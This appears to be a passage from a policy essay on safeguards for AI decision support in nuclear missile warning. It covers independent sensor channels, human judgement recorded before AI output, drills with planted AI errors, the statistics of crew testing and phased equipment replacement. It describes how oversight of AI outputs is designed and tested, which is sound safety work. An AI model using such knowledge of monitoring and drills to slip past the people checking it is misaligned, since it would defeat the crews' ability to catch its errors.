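The evidence is strongest for a separate channel. Direct sensor feeds helped officers reject the false attack warnings of 1979 and 1980, and the earlier calculation showed how much an independent report adds when other sensors share one model. The people on that channel must report before they learn the AI's conclusion, because otherwise it could influence their report, which would then not be independent.

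The case for displaying raw data is weaker, because Skitka's students and the *Vincennes* crew both made mistakes with correct data in front of them. To make a label quick to check, designers should first show the few infrared images it is based on and keep the full recording available.

Displaying an uncertainty score could do harm. A score of 0.8 is useful only if about 80% of the events with that score turn out to be missiles, and engineers cannot check this for a mass attack. Separate scores for each sensor are safer than one combined score, as the earlier fusion example showed.

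Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a presentation about safety reviews in the civil nuclear industry, gives a reason to record the human assessment before showing reviewers the AI output. He argues that reviewers who routinely see AI output before forming their own judgement gradually change how they review, and have difficulty noticing the change. Experiments on single decisions mostly support judging first. A warning centre could limit the burden by requiring this step only for events serious enough to start a conference.

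Stein also warns that reviewers may treat the absence of an alert as evidence that nothing is wrong. Having reviewers record their own judgement first cannot prevent this. As one remedy, analysts could inspect a random sample of the signals the software discarded. They could do this after a shift, but not during an attack.

There is modest evidence for running drills with wrong AI output. Training helped Skitka's students deal with wrong instructions, but not with missing alerts. Drills should therefore include real events that the software fails to flag. They should also include correct outputs, so that crews do not learn to reject everything. The drills need equipment that cannot send a simulated attack to the live display.

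By the 3/n rule, a crew that catches all 30 planted errors in drills could still have a true miss rate as high as 10%. Commanders would need about 60 drills without a miss to show that the crew catches at least 95% of errors, the break-even rate in the earlier AI filter example. Showing 99% would take about 300 drills, or nearly six years at one planted error a week.

Audit logs let investigators reconstruct what the software displayed, which version was running and how the crew responded, though they do not help an officer during a warning. The *Vincennes* investigators had the ship's recordings, but NORAD had no such records of its computers' errors before June 1980. Hays also suggests that qualified operators could flag and revise AI outputs, with a record of each change. This would preserve what crews learn, but engineers would have to test any correction before it altered the live model.

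Manual operation matters because an officer who cannot work without the AI has little power to reject it. Hays recommends systems that lose performance gradually when a part fails, but this design principle doesn't show that crews could manage without the AI. Missile-defence crews can no longer sort radar tracks by eye, so their "manual" mode would probably use older, rule-based software. Commanders could test it by switching the AI off without notice during an exercise and timing the crew's assessment. The manual mode would be too slow if the crew needed 12 minutes and a real attack would leave them only ten.

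### What crews are scored on

Crews may learn from their test scores what their commanders value. In 2020 Strategic Command released to the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, parts of an instruction on testing nuclear weapons. The institute's director, Peter Hayes (not the Peter Hays who drew up the risk levels), examines the instruction in *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026).

The instruction requires the armed services to estimate how likely crews are to receive a valid emergency action message, and how likely they are to complete every step needed to commit a weapon within the time limit. The steps include decoding and authenticating the message and unlocking the weapon. Hayes adds that the command uses the results to find weaknesses but leaves them out of its weapon reliability figures.

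Crews score well on these measures by following procedure. Authentication is one of the steps, but the test order is valid, so the score cannot show how often a crew would refuse a false order. None of the measures Hayes quotes gives credit for justified doubt. The services may test refusals under other rules, and the command has redacted many of the thresholds in this instruction.

An emphasis on procedure is mostly appropriate for launch crews, who judge only whether an order is authentic. Testers could include some invalid messages and count how many the crews refuse. Warning crews need a different test, because if testers scored them only on speed and completeness, a crew that forwarded every AI label on time would get full marks without catching any errors. Hayes's abstract gives the instruction a title about missile warning, but the passages he quotes concern weapons and launch crews,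 so they don't show how the command scores warning crews.

A better test for warning crews would measure the share of real events they report in time and the share of false ones they question. It should give full credit for a doubt only if the crew can point to evidence, such as a radar that shows no track. Petrov would have earned credit on this test for noting that his system was new, but not for his gut feeling. Scoring crews' reasons would discourage them from questioning everything just to be safe.

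Hayes also lists measures that an AI-enabled system would need, including false alarm rates, resistance to deceptive inputs and the timing of exchanges between people and software. Strategic Command may have added some of these since 2020. But Hayes doubts that such figures can show how the system would perform in a nuclear war. He cites Ashton Carter, a later Secretary of Defense, who argued in 1987 that links would fail and recover so unpredictably during an attack that a single probability of staying connected would mean little. Strategic Command grades one airborne link to the missile silos as green at 99% connectivity and red below 96%. Hayes fears that such precise grades give commanders false confidence. Drill scores for warning crews could also make commanders overconfident.

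### Replacing old equipment in the meantime

Gathering this evidence takes time, and the existing equipment ages in the meantime. Hayes quotes General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, who told Congress in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear forces once in 27 months. Hyten said he could not effectively explain why the system, built 50 years earlier, was so reliable, and he expected it to need replacing in about a decade. By the 3/n rule, 27 months without a loss of contact shows only that such losses happen on fewer than about one day in 270 in peacetime.

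Officials could reasonably object to holding new software to a standard the old system has never met, because the resulting delay might keep worse equipment in service. NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* adds to the pressure for change by recommending that modernisation emphasise innovation instead of replacing Cold War systems.

The objection is strongest where AI would take over a function that already works badly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction* covers such cases with safety claims that compare a new system with an existing one. If a classifier made fewer errors than today's warning rules on the same recorded events, and crews still caught its remaining errors, there would be a good case for using it even without three million tests.

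Most replacement work does not have to wait for AI. Engineers can install a new radio, satellite or radar receiver with conventional software and add a trained model later, when they have enough evidence. This works only if the contract requires the equipment to function without the model.

Low-risk uses can go first. Predictive maintenance is a sensible start because engineers can keep their normal inspection schedule as a safeguard and would learn within months which predictions were wrong. They would also gain experience of how trained models fail before anyone used one in missile warning. A program that monitors radars could follow, as long as it only helped engineers schedule repairs. If commanders later wanted to show its assessments to warning officers, they would need to run new tests first.
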